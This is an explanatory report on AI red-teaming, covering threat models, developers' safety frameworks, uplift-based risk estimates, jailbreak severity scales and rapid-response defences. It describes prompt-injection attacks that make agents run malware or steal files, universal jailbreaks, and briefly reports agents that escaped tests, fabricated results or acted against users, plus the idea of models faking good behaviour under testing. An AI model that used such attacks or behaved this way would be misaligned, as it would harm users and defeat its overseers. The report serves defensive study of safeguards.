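The developer will already know about much of what an outside red team finds. If the team reports 30 attack routes and 24 are already on the developer's list, the developer has learned of six new ones. The other 24 still have some value, because they are routes that outsiders can find without help, and real attackers may find them too. A team with the same background as the developer's own staff will probably miss many of the same routes that the staff missed.

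Keeping the team uninformed also conflicts with how cybersecurity firms usually organise this work. Sinha and colleagues describe rules of engagement, an agreement in which the system's owner sets the scope of the test, the attackers to imitate and the priorities. If the owner includes all of this, it has given the testers most of its list. It could instead begin with only the legal limits, the systems that testers must not touch and how to report an emergency, then add the attacker profiles after the team delivers its first findings.

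### The dispute over realistic threats

Researchers disagree about how much time red teams should spend on threats that no real attacker has yet posed. Sinha and colleagues want each team to write a threat model that is as specific as possible and stick to it closely. They then want the team to focus on the weaknesses that could do the most harm and that attackers are most likely to exploit.

They think AI red-teamers often skip this step. Some jailbreak researchers, for instance, treat getting a forbidden answer out of a model as a success without checking whether an ordinary web search would have turned up the same information. In a review they cite, none of the 99 papers on AI red-teaming reported a pre-engagement stage, when a red team and its host normally agree on the scope and the threat model. Some red teams may have done this planning without reporting it, but readers can't judge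 whether an attack matters without knowing the threat model.

A realistic threat model keeps a team from spending time on attacks that nobody would bother with. For example, Microsoft's testers found outdated video software in one of the company's products, and a criminal who knew about it would not have needed an elaborate jailbreak.

A team that ranks threats by how often they have happened will put new kinds of attacker near the bottom. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, "currently appear to pose very little risk" or had shown such behaviour only in artificial scenarios. They added that the concern might grow as agents became more capable. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it would have given a red team little reason to prepare for what happened at Hugging Face the next year.

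The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results. A team that profiles only real adversaries can now include such agents, but it does so after the first victims have been attacked.

Asking for a clear threat model can also lead a developer to leave a risk unstudied. Stelling and colleagues report that the AI company Cohere excludes autonomous and self-replicating AI from the risks it covers, partly because studies of them often lack "clear theoretical threat models". Cohere isn't among the five developers that Stelling and colleagues consider the most advanced, so its decision may do little harm. The same reasoning would be more dangerous at a company whose models were the first to have these abilities,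 since nobody else could have studied them yet.

Developers who prepare only for known adversaries may learn about other threats too late. Stelling and colleagues observe that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents. This may not work for AI, because some possible harms, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, could be irreversible or affect the whole world. New AI abilities may also bring risks unlike the ones developers already track.

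People can imagine more threats than a red team can test thoroughly. A team that divides 100 working days equally among 50 speculative threats has two days for each, which is probably too little to find attacks that are hard to discover. The developer might then take 50 brief, unsuccessful attempts as evidence that the system is safe. If a tester does produce alarming behaviour under very artificial conditions, the developer still has to work out whether it could happen elsewhere.

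The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, and mainly about how much evidence a threat needs before a team spends time on it. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models for discovering new techniques, as long as the models are thorough and grounded in reality, and also recommend tests for rare failures. Stelling and colleagues give developers credit for matching the methods and resources of real attackers.

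A developer can use open-ended search to find possible threats and explicit threat models to rank them. After discovering that GPT‑4o could imitate a user's voice, for example, a developer could ask who would exploit this, how they would get a recording of the victim, and whether existing voice-cloning software already worked better. If it did, the risk of fraud might be a low priority. The finding could still matter because ordinary users might be disturbed to hear the product answer in their own voice.

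Some threats will rank low only because nobody has seen them yet. The developer can decide in advance what evidence would raise their priority, such as the first sign that an agent is probing its test environment. The developer also needs to reserve some testing time for open-ended search, since known threats are usually more urgent and could otherwise take up all of it.

### How developers' safety frameworks scored

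Developers promise very little of this open-ended search in their published safety policies. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies, the policies in which developers describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledged the subject.

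Two of the criteria cover searches for unknown risks. A search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the combined score, and a search by outsiders counts for 30%. For each, the company should commit to a dedicated search before it releases a model, describe the team's time, resources, access and expertise, and explain why they are adequate. The team can look for entirely new risks or for changes in familiar ones. For example, a model that accepts much longer prompts may learn a task from examples that an earlier version couldn't have used.

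Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on the two criteria combined. NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 scored 7%, and Amazon scored 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process designed to find any.

The table compares these scores with those for some related commitments.

| What the company should describe | Range of scores | Companies at 0% | Highest score |
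| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A search for unknown risks by its own staff before release | 0–10% | 9 | Amazon, G42, NVIDIA |
| The same search by outsiders | 0–10% | 11 | Amazon |
| A way to add red-team findings to its risk models | 0–10% | 11 | NVIDIA |
| A search for new risks after release | 0–50% | 3 | Meta, Cohere |
| Indicators of outside changes, such as more cyberattacks that use AI | 0–50% | 6 | Google DeepMind |
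| Tests of a model's abilities that match what real attackers could do | 0–90% | 5 | OpenAI |

OpenAI scored 90% for matching the efforts of real attackers and 0% for searching for unknown risks before release. Meta also scored 0% for that search, though it did best on risk modelling, with 41%, because it published concrete threat scenarios. These companies explain how they prepare for attackers they can already describe but say almost nothing about how they look for others.

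The third row matters most for combining the two approaches. A risk model is an account of how a danger could lead to harm, and Stelling and colleagues want developers to revise their risk models whenever a red team finds a new risk. Otherwise, a red team could discover a new kind of attacker through open-ended search and the developer might never add it to its plans.

Companies can't fix their low scores on unknown risks by copying one another. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, but only 10% on unknown risks. A company that cares mainly about its total also has little incentive to improve on unknown risks, because the two criteria that cover them make up just 5% of the overall score.

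The companies may still search for unknown risks despite their low scores. Stelling and colleagues counted only what each company had written in its framework, so OpenAI got no credit for the open-ended testing it had described elsewhere. Anthropic got no credit for similar work it had published in 2022, since it may have stopped doing that work. The scores also depend on judgement, although several researchers checked them. In addition, SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had assessed, so its score may no longer apply.

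OpenAI made a stronger commitment in an early version of its framework. It promised a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

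## How a new route changes the risk estimate

When a red team finds a new attack route, the developer learns that it had underestimated the danger the system already posed. How much it should raise its estimate depends on who could use the route and what they would get from it. A route that takes a specialist weeks to find and produces one vague answer may hardly matter, but if a novice can copy a route from a web forum, the developer may have to restrict access to the model.

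The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for several developers. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers need thresholds before they can base decisions on such tests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written by institute staff and outside researchers, shows one way to connect tests to decisions. It follows a hypothetical developer from its first red-team test to its decision about release.

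### From red-team hours to a curve

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In the example, the developer knows that its assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, T, which might be a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year. The developer is worried about novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

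Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would ask along the way. This is difficult when there are many ways to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy to get help with, because testers who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

The red team then tries to get the answers. Testers can word the requests however they like, start with the easiest, and use anything a real novice could get, including jailbreaks sold on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer plots a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester got the model to fulfill in a given amount of time.

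A lazy red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer therefore hires skilled contractors who own no shares in the company, pays them bonuses for successful attacks, and drops those who do much worse than the others.

Banning testers' accounts would make the test slow and erratic, because testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds to their total the time a real user would have lost. A second red team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. If replacing an account takes two days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer adds ten days to that tester's total.

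The test must also account for how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A real novice can use only a few answers a day, so a jailbreak may stop working before it has helped much. A tester with the same jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. So during the test, the developer retrains the models after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

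Finally, the developer combines the adjusted curves and extends the result beyond the period it tested.

### The uplift model

The combined curve shows how much the safeguards slow people down, but not how much harm that prevents. For that, Clymer and colleagues use a model of uplift, which is how much further an attacker gets with the AI system than with the other tools available. They calculate the yearly risk like this:

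R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. The chance that an attempt succeeds after time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which it compares with T. (In the paper, the formula for the world without the assistant contains the success chance for an unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

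The red team's results enter through p(t). Suppose a novice makes Q requests per day to an unguarded assistant, and that getting r answers past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, a novice who makes three requests a day needs 20 days to make 60 requests to an assistant without safeguards. If getting past safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. If a new route cuts the added time to four days, the novice needs only 24. More people will persist for 24 days than for 60, so the estimated risk goes up.

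The table shows where each input comes from.

| Input | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Time needed to get past refusal training and classifiers | Measurement by the red team |
| Time lost to account bans | Measurement by a second red team, plus expert judgement about illegal methods it can't try |
| Choice of harmful requests | Expert judgement |
| Requests per day with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement based on tests of the model's abilities |
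| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement based on tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| How long people keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |

Most of the inputs are judgements, and errors in them can make the risk estimate wrong however carefully the red team worked. If the experts' figure for yearly attempts is ten times too low, the estimate will be ten times too low as well. The developer can be more confident about how much a new route multiplies the risk from the guarded assistant. The number of attempts and the damage per success appear in both the old and new estimates, so errors in them cancel out when the developer divides one by the other, although errors about how long people keep trying do not.

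Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. That may be hard for the assumption about time, since an assistant could also help someone cause more damage in the same number of days. Too much caution is also a problem, because a developer that keeps raising false alarms will restrict its product for no reason.

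The safety case depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer writing a safety case now would need to check whether this still holds for its current model.

### A worked example

A new route can increase the expected number of attempts by reducing the hours an attack takes. Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to misuse a model in a certain way. Getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours, and 2% of these people would spend that long, so the developer expects 20 serious attempts a year. Then a new route cuts the time to 5 hours, which 30% of them would spend. If the route stays open, the developer should expect 300 serious attempts a year.

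If the developer closes the route, the increase lasts only as long as the route was open. Assuming that attempts are spread evenly over the year:

extra attempts = 280 × days open / 365

A route that is open for 7 days adds about 5 attempts, and one that is open for 30 days adds about 23.

The count of extra attempts starts when attackers learn the route, which may be well before the developer does. If criminals had already been using it for 60 days and the fix took another seven, there would be about 51 extra attempts instead of 5. If the red team found the route first and the developer fixed it before any attacker discovered it, there would be none.

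To compare the result with a threshold, the developer also has to estimate the harm. Suppose help from the model adds one percentage point to the chance that a serious attempt causes a disaster. The original 20 attempts would add 0.2 disasters a year, and 300 attempts would add 3. If the developer's limit is 0.5 disasters a year, that allows 50 attempts, 30 more than the original 20. The new route would add those 30 in about 39 days.

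That deadline is sensitive to guesses about how many people would attempt misuse. The red team can measure the fall from 50 hours to 5, but someone has to estimate how many people would spend 5 hours. If the share is 10% instead of 30%, the route adds 80 attempts a year and the developer has about 137 days. If the share is 30% but news of the jailbreak doubles the number of would-be misusers to 2,000, the deadline is about 19 days.

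Counting attempts also leaves out how long each one takes. People who need the model's help for months may fail if they lose it after three weeks. Clymer and colleagues account for this with a simulation in which people start attempts at different times and a universal jailbreak then suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. The hypothetical developer in their example promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would respond before the risk passed the threshold.

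A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

Anthropic took a less numerical approach in its May 2025 report on the safeguards for its models. It thought the risk of catastrophe could not yet be estimated confidently, so it aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It did estimate that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer. In the invented example, a route open on 10 to 20 percent of days would add 28 to 56 attempts a year. Anthropic expected the actual harm to be lower because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

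### Why old attacks give a lower bound

All these calculations depend on which attacks the testers tried. A real attacker can choose any attack on the developer's list or look for a new one, so the best attack available is at least as good as the best one on the list. If the best attack on the list works 11% of the time, a skilled attacker can succeed at least 11% of the time on the same tasks, apart from sampling error. Attackers as a group may do worse, because many won't know the best attack.

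In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an experiment that showed how large the gap can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on agents powered by the upgraded October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and counted an attack as successful if the agent followed the hidden instructions.

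The upgraded model resisted the benchmark's own attacks much better than its predecessor had. Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes then designed attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in a simulated office and tested them on others, to check that they worked beyond the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems, which the red-teamers had not designed them for.

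A developer that used only the 11% figure would have thought the agent was fairly secure. But CAISI does not say how long the red team worked, so a developer can't tell from the 81% figure how much work an attacker would need. The model is also two years old, and results vary between companies. In a later evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading US models.

Repeated attempts widen the gap further. In CAISI's tests of five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the researchers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, so the developer can't apply the usual formula for repeated attempts to the average.

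The average also combines tasks that do very different amounts of damage. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The agent often ran the program, so this task could account for most of the risk. A third was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. The agent seldom completed this task, but CAISI warns that developers should still take it seriously because the damage would be so great.

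Developers still publish success rates for attacks they already know about. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Like Anthropic's 99.7% blocking rate, this result is weak evidence about new kinds of attack, although OpenAI's separate classifiers might stop some attacks that get past the model.

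### Expert hours per jailbreak

UK AISI often reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure doesn't depend on a fixed list of attacks, because the experts can invent new ones when the old ones fail. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The time needed to get past safeguards rose sharply for some models. UK AISI compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers to requests about biological misuse. On the second, getting such answers took over seven hours of expert work and a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

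That progress may not extend to other kinds of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content on the same model. A developer that measured only the time for biological misuse might use the wrong value for other kinds of misuse in its risk estimate.

The latest published figure is for GPT‑5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. But UK AISI took only six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

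The seven-hour test covered biology, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, and the six-hour test covered cyberattacks. The fall from seven hours to six therefore does not mean that safeguards got weaker.

The number of hours the experts need also depends on their access. OpenAI says it gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor its models. During tests of its biological safeguards, it also switched off some protections so that the institute could examine others separately. An outsider with the same skills but none of this access would probably take longer.

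Automation can make the figures misleading in the other direction. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team using a custom algorithm to send an unnamed model thousands of prompts until it complied. An expert might spend an hour setting up such a search, then leave it running overnight. Counting only the expert's hour would leave out the computing time, which an attacker would have to pay for.

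To use these figures in an uplift model, a developer also needs to know how much additional work each answer takes once someone has the jailbreak. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge still needed hours for the last question, but later users would need almost no time with a jailbreak that worked on everything immediately.

### Whether the answers help anyone

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get poor answers. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. One way to test this is to give novices a jailbreak and see what they can do with it.

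Anthropic did this in a preliminary trial described in its May 2025 report. It recruited 24 people with a background in science or engineering but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus.

Anthropic divided participants into three groups of eight. The first had only internet search. The second had internet search and an AI model without safeguards. The third used a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. Biosecurity experts graded the participants' plans.

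The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. Those with the jailbroken model did about as well as those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less useful.

This result shows that a route can get answers past the safeguards and still provide little uplift. In the worked example, if the jailbroken answers gave only a tenth of the benefit, the 300 attempts would add 0.3 disasters a year instead of 3, and the developer would still be below its threshold of 0.5.

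However, the trial had only eight people per group. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The jailbreak could have helped moderately without the trial detecting it. The trial also tested written plans and did not show whether anyone could carry them out in a laboratory.

Participants with the jailbreak had trouble getting access to the model and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave them three days instead of two. The extra day could have helped them, but the interruptions could have set them back. Anthropic confirmed that the participants could use the tool to get answers about virology, but it can't rule out that the technical trouble caused some of their poor performance.

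Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much. UK AISI gives a good reason for this warning, reporting that its own universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would provide it. A developer therefore needs to test the new jailbreak itself before lowering its risk estimate. Until then, it is safer to assume that the answers are as useful as those from a model with no safeguards.

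### A scale for severity

A developer can't run a trial like this for every report it receives. Some faster methods rate each jailbreak using a few questions. Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, after the dispute over Fable 5. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
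| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output that could do severe harm | Nothing beyond what other tools provide |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | The model does most of the work | The user needs a lot of skill with language models |
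| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to one of five levels: CJS‑0 (informational), CJS‑1 (low), CJS‑2 (medium), CJS‑3 (high) and CJS‑4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. IT Brief New Zealand reports that one of the company's examples of a CJS‑4 is a public prompt that disables safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. An attack exercise found in ordinary tutorials gets a CJS‑0.

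The axes correspond roughly to parts of the uplift model. Capability gain affects the chance of success, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how much time an attacker must spend. Breadth affects how many of the necessary requests the technique can get answered. The think tank CNAS (2026) uses "universal jailbreak" in its strictest sense, for added text that works on many requests, even in unrelated areas. The severity scale counts only the cyber part of such a jailbreak, so its rating could be too low for a developer that also worries about biology.

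The assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Adding the scores can understate the risk from a jailbreak that is extreme in only one way. For example, a narrow, unreliable technique might make the model reveal a serious, previously unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. The low score for breadth would reduce the total, but the flaw alone could justify a higher level. Anthropic would also consider raising the level if no fix was likely soon or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses.

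If the assessor scores capability gain as zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a CJS‑0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and the jailbreak gets a more severe rating. In the last example, a present-day model does essentially the same thing, but the capability gain is zero because every scanner can now detect Log4Shell.

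This is sensible for Log4Shell, since an attacker gains nothing by asking a model to find it today. It also deals with a problem in setting fixed limits for cyber risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an ability considered advanced now may later become common in defensive work.

The moving baseline works less well when the tools that have caught up are other AI models. Suppose five companies release models that can all find the same kind of unknown flaw. Each company can correctly say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing beyond what attackers could get from the other four, so all five jailbreaks are rated CJS‑0. Yet attackers can do something they couldn't do before the models came out. In its 2025 report on biological and other weapons, Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring harm against the tools attackers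 would have had in 2023. A developer could report both comparisons, using the current one to decide how urgent a particular jailbreak is and the fixed one to track how much risk the industry has added.

### When developers grade themselves

The draft does not require scorers to be independent of the developer, so the conflict of interest that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise remains. The rule about the floor only prevents the developer from lowering the result after the calculation, not from choosing low scores in the first place. The developer can lower the result most through the capability gain score, since a zero there overrides the other three axes.

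The risk estimate can depend on how the developer compares its model with other tools. Suppose a jailbroken model searches a million lines of code and finds a flaw on its own. A weaker model might find the same flaw if the tester gave it the right 50 lines. The developer could report that other models can find the flaw too, even though the hard part was knowing where to look. A fair test would give both models the same code, instructions and number of attempts.

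If the developer published those details, outsiders could repeat the comparison on any model they can access. They could also check breadth by trying the technique on other tasks. Discoverability is much harder to verify. A criminal group may already have the jailbreak without anyone else knowing, so a developer could reasonably assume that a technique is secret and be wrong.

Even so, the draft is better than a developer simply announcing that a jailbreak is minor. Critics can dispute a score on one axis and say what evidence would change it. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft and hopes that governments and other developers will agree on a common standard. Several outside experts could score the same jailbreaks without seeing Anthropic's ratings. If their scores were often higher, the company would have to explain why.

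Another option is to replace some of the judgement with a formula. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, describes its 0-to-10 score in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of tested companies whose models are affected counts for 25% of the score, and the share of tested models affected counts for 15%. The rest depends on how well the technique works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are.

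Outsiders can check the first 40% of the score by running the jailbreak and counting the companies and models it works on, but someone still has to judge the danger. The formula can also rank jailbreaks very differently from Anthropic's scale. If two techniques get full marks on the rest of the formula, one that works on a single model out of ten, from one of five companies, scores 6.65, and one that works on all ten scores 10. On Anthropic's scale, the technique that works on only one model could be the more serious, because attackers might not be able to get the same help anywhere else.

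## How a new route changes which defences come first

A new attack route can change which defence a developer should build next. Suppose a developer expects disguised requests to cause 10 units of harm a year and stolen customer accounts to cause 6. Then its red team finds that requests written inside images also get through, and the developer expects these to cause 12. It can improve its input classifier, its output classifier or its login checks, each at the same cost. The table gives invented figures for how much harm each improvement would prevent on its own.

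| Improvement | Disguised requests | Stolen accounts | Requests in images | Total before the discovery | Total after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input classifier | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Login checks | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Output classifier | 4 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Before the discovery, the developer should improve the input classifier first and the output classifier last. Afterwards, the developer should improve the output classifier first, which reduces the harm from disguised requests to 6 units. If a better input classifier would stop 80% of the remaining harmful requests, it would prevent 4.8 units, slightly less than the login checks would. So the input classifier moves from first to last, even though the red team learned nothing new about disguised requests.

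Improvements like these can take months, and the developer also has to decide what to do about the new route in the meantime.

### Five responses, from narrowest to broadest

A developer can block the reported attack, train a classifier designed to detect all attacks of that type, add or change a layer of defence, restrict access or tools, or delay or withdraw the system.

| Response | Speed | Cost to legitimate users | Sign that it has failed |
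| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the reported attack | Hours | Usually very small | A reworded version works |
| Train against the class | 1 to 10 days | More false alarms on related subjects | Other versions still work |
| Add or change a layer | Weeks to months | Slower or more expensive answers, and new false alarms | The attack gets through the old and new layers together |
| Restrict access or tools | Hours to weeks | Some people lose features they need | Attackers use approved accounts or find another tool |
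| Delay or withdraw the system | Hours | Everyone loses the product | Attackers do the same thing with another model or a copy |

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report estimates that adjusting a classifier takes 1 to 10 days and that new defences take weeks to months. The other times are rough and depend on what the developer has already built. For example, a developer can restrict a feature to approved users within hours only if it already has a way to approve them.

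Blocking one attack is most useful when many people are copying the same text from the internet. A simple filter can recognise the text, and few harmless requests will contain it. But the filter won't stop anyone with the skill to rewrite the attack.

A new layer can protect against more attacks, but its drawbacks affect every user. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made them hard to use in a product. At that rate, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would refuse about 38,000 of them. The newer classifiers need much less computation and resist attacks better, so a layer that is impractical when a route first appears may become practical later.

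Restricting access affects fewer people, but they may be the ones who need the model most. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Criminals need the same help, and Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking this work until it can better limit access to people it trusts. A developer can also restrict a tool. If an attacker's email makes an assistant send private messages, the developer can require the user to approve every message before it is sent. This slows the user down but works even if nobody knows how to recognise the malicious email.

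A developer has to keep monitoring to notice when a response has failed. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this requirement hurts the company's relationship with customers.

### A rule for choosing

A developer can choose among these responses by working out how long the route can safely stay open:

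days available = extra harm the developer can accept / (extra attempts per day × expected harm per attempt)

In the earlier invented example, where a new route cut the time needed for an attack from 50 hours to 5, the developer had about 39 days. If each extra attempt were ten times as dangerous, the developer would have only four days.

The developer then rules out responses that are too narrow. A filter for one piece of text won't help much if the technique works in thousands of forms. Of the effective responses it can finish in time, it should choose the one that burdens legitimate users least. If it can't finish any lasting repair in time, it should restrict or withdraw the system until one is ready.

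Suppose the developer has 39 days to respond. If training a classifier to detect this class of attack takes ten days, it can do that and leave the product running. If the attack needs a new kind of defence that takes 90 days to build, the developer should restrict the affected feature within the 39 days and keep it restricted until the new defence has passed its tests. If it has only two days and the whole model is affected, it should withdraw the model.

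The developer usually doesn't know when attackers learned the route and may have misjudged the harm, so it should act well before the calculated deadline. A restriction it can lift quickly is a good choice while it investigates, though users still lose something if the report turns out to be trivial.

Anthropic's 2025 report lists similar considerations: whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works and on how many requests, what it would take to build a response, and how that response would affect legitimate users. The company doesn't give a formula for weighing them. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

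### Rapid response

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes an approach to jailbreaks with three parts: make them harder to find, detect them when they happen, and improve the defences afterwards. Rapid response is a method for making those improvements within days. The developer takes one or a few examples of a successful attack, has a language model write many variations, and trains a classifier to recognise them all.

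The idea comes from *Rapid Response*, in which Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested it on GPT‑4o and two small open models, all now old, using six known kinds of jailbreak. They had a language model summarise how each example worked, then write attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, producing about 1,000 variations of each kind. They added harmless requests so that the defence would learn to tell them from attacks, and compared five ways of using the material.

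The best method Peng and colleagues tested was retraining the classifier that checked incoming requests. After training on one example of each kind of jailbreak, the classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as one that used a different code to disguise the request, by a factor of more than 15. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to look for, also worked well against similar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness against the altered ones.

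An attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. If an altered attack's success rate fell from 48% to 3.2%, 30 independent attempts would give about a 62% chance of at least one success.

Anthropic later tested rapid response on attacks by people. It took about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme and divided them into an earlier and a later half. It then trained a classifier on variations of the earlier prompts and tested it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If the halves were the same size, about 42 prompts succeeded instead of 880.

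Testing the classifier on later prompts is better than testing it on the attacks it learned from, but the test is still fairly easy. The people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifiers, so they could not adapt to the new one. Many of them had probably written some of the earlier prompts too. The result shows that rapid response works well against attackers who keep using the same methods, but it gives less evidence of what they would do after their favourite technique stopped working.

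Anthropic created the new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and tested it in one to two hours, although deployment could take days. With training this fast, most of the delay will come from noticing the attack and deploying the fix.

The new classifier also raised more false alarms. On a set of advanced biology questions, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions were much closer to the forbidden subject than most users' requests are, so the increase in ordinary use would have been smaller. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse the increase by training on more harmless biology.

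### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one bypass was, and the public lost access to a model for two and a half weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

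Researchers at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the results. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Amazon has said little in public, though a spokesperson told Fox Business that governments sometimes ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

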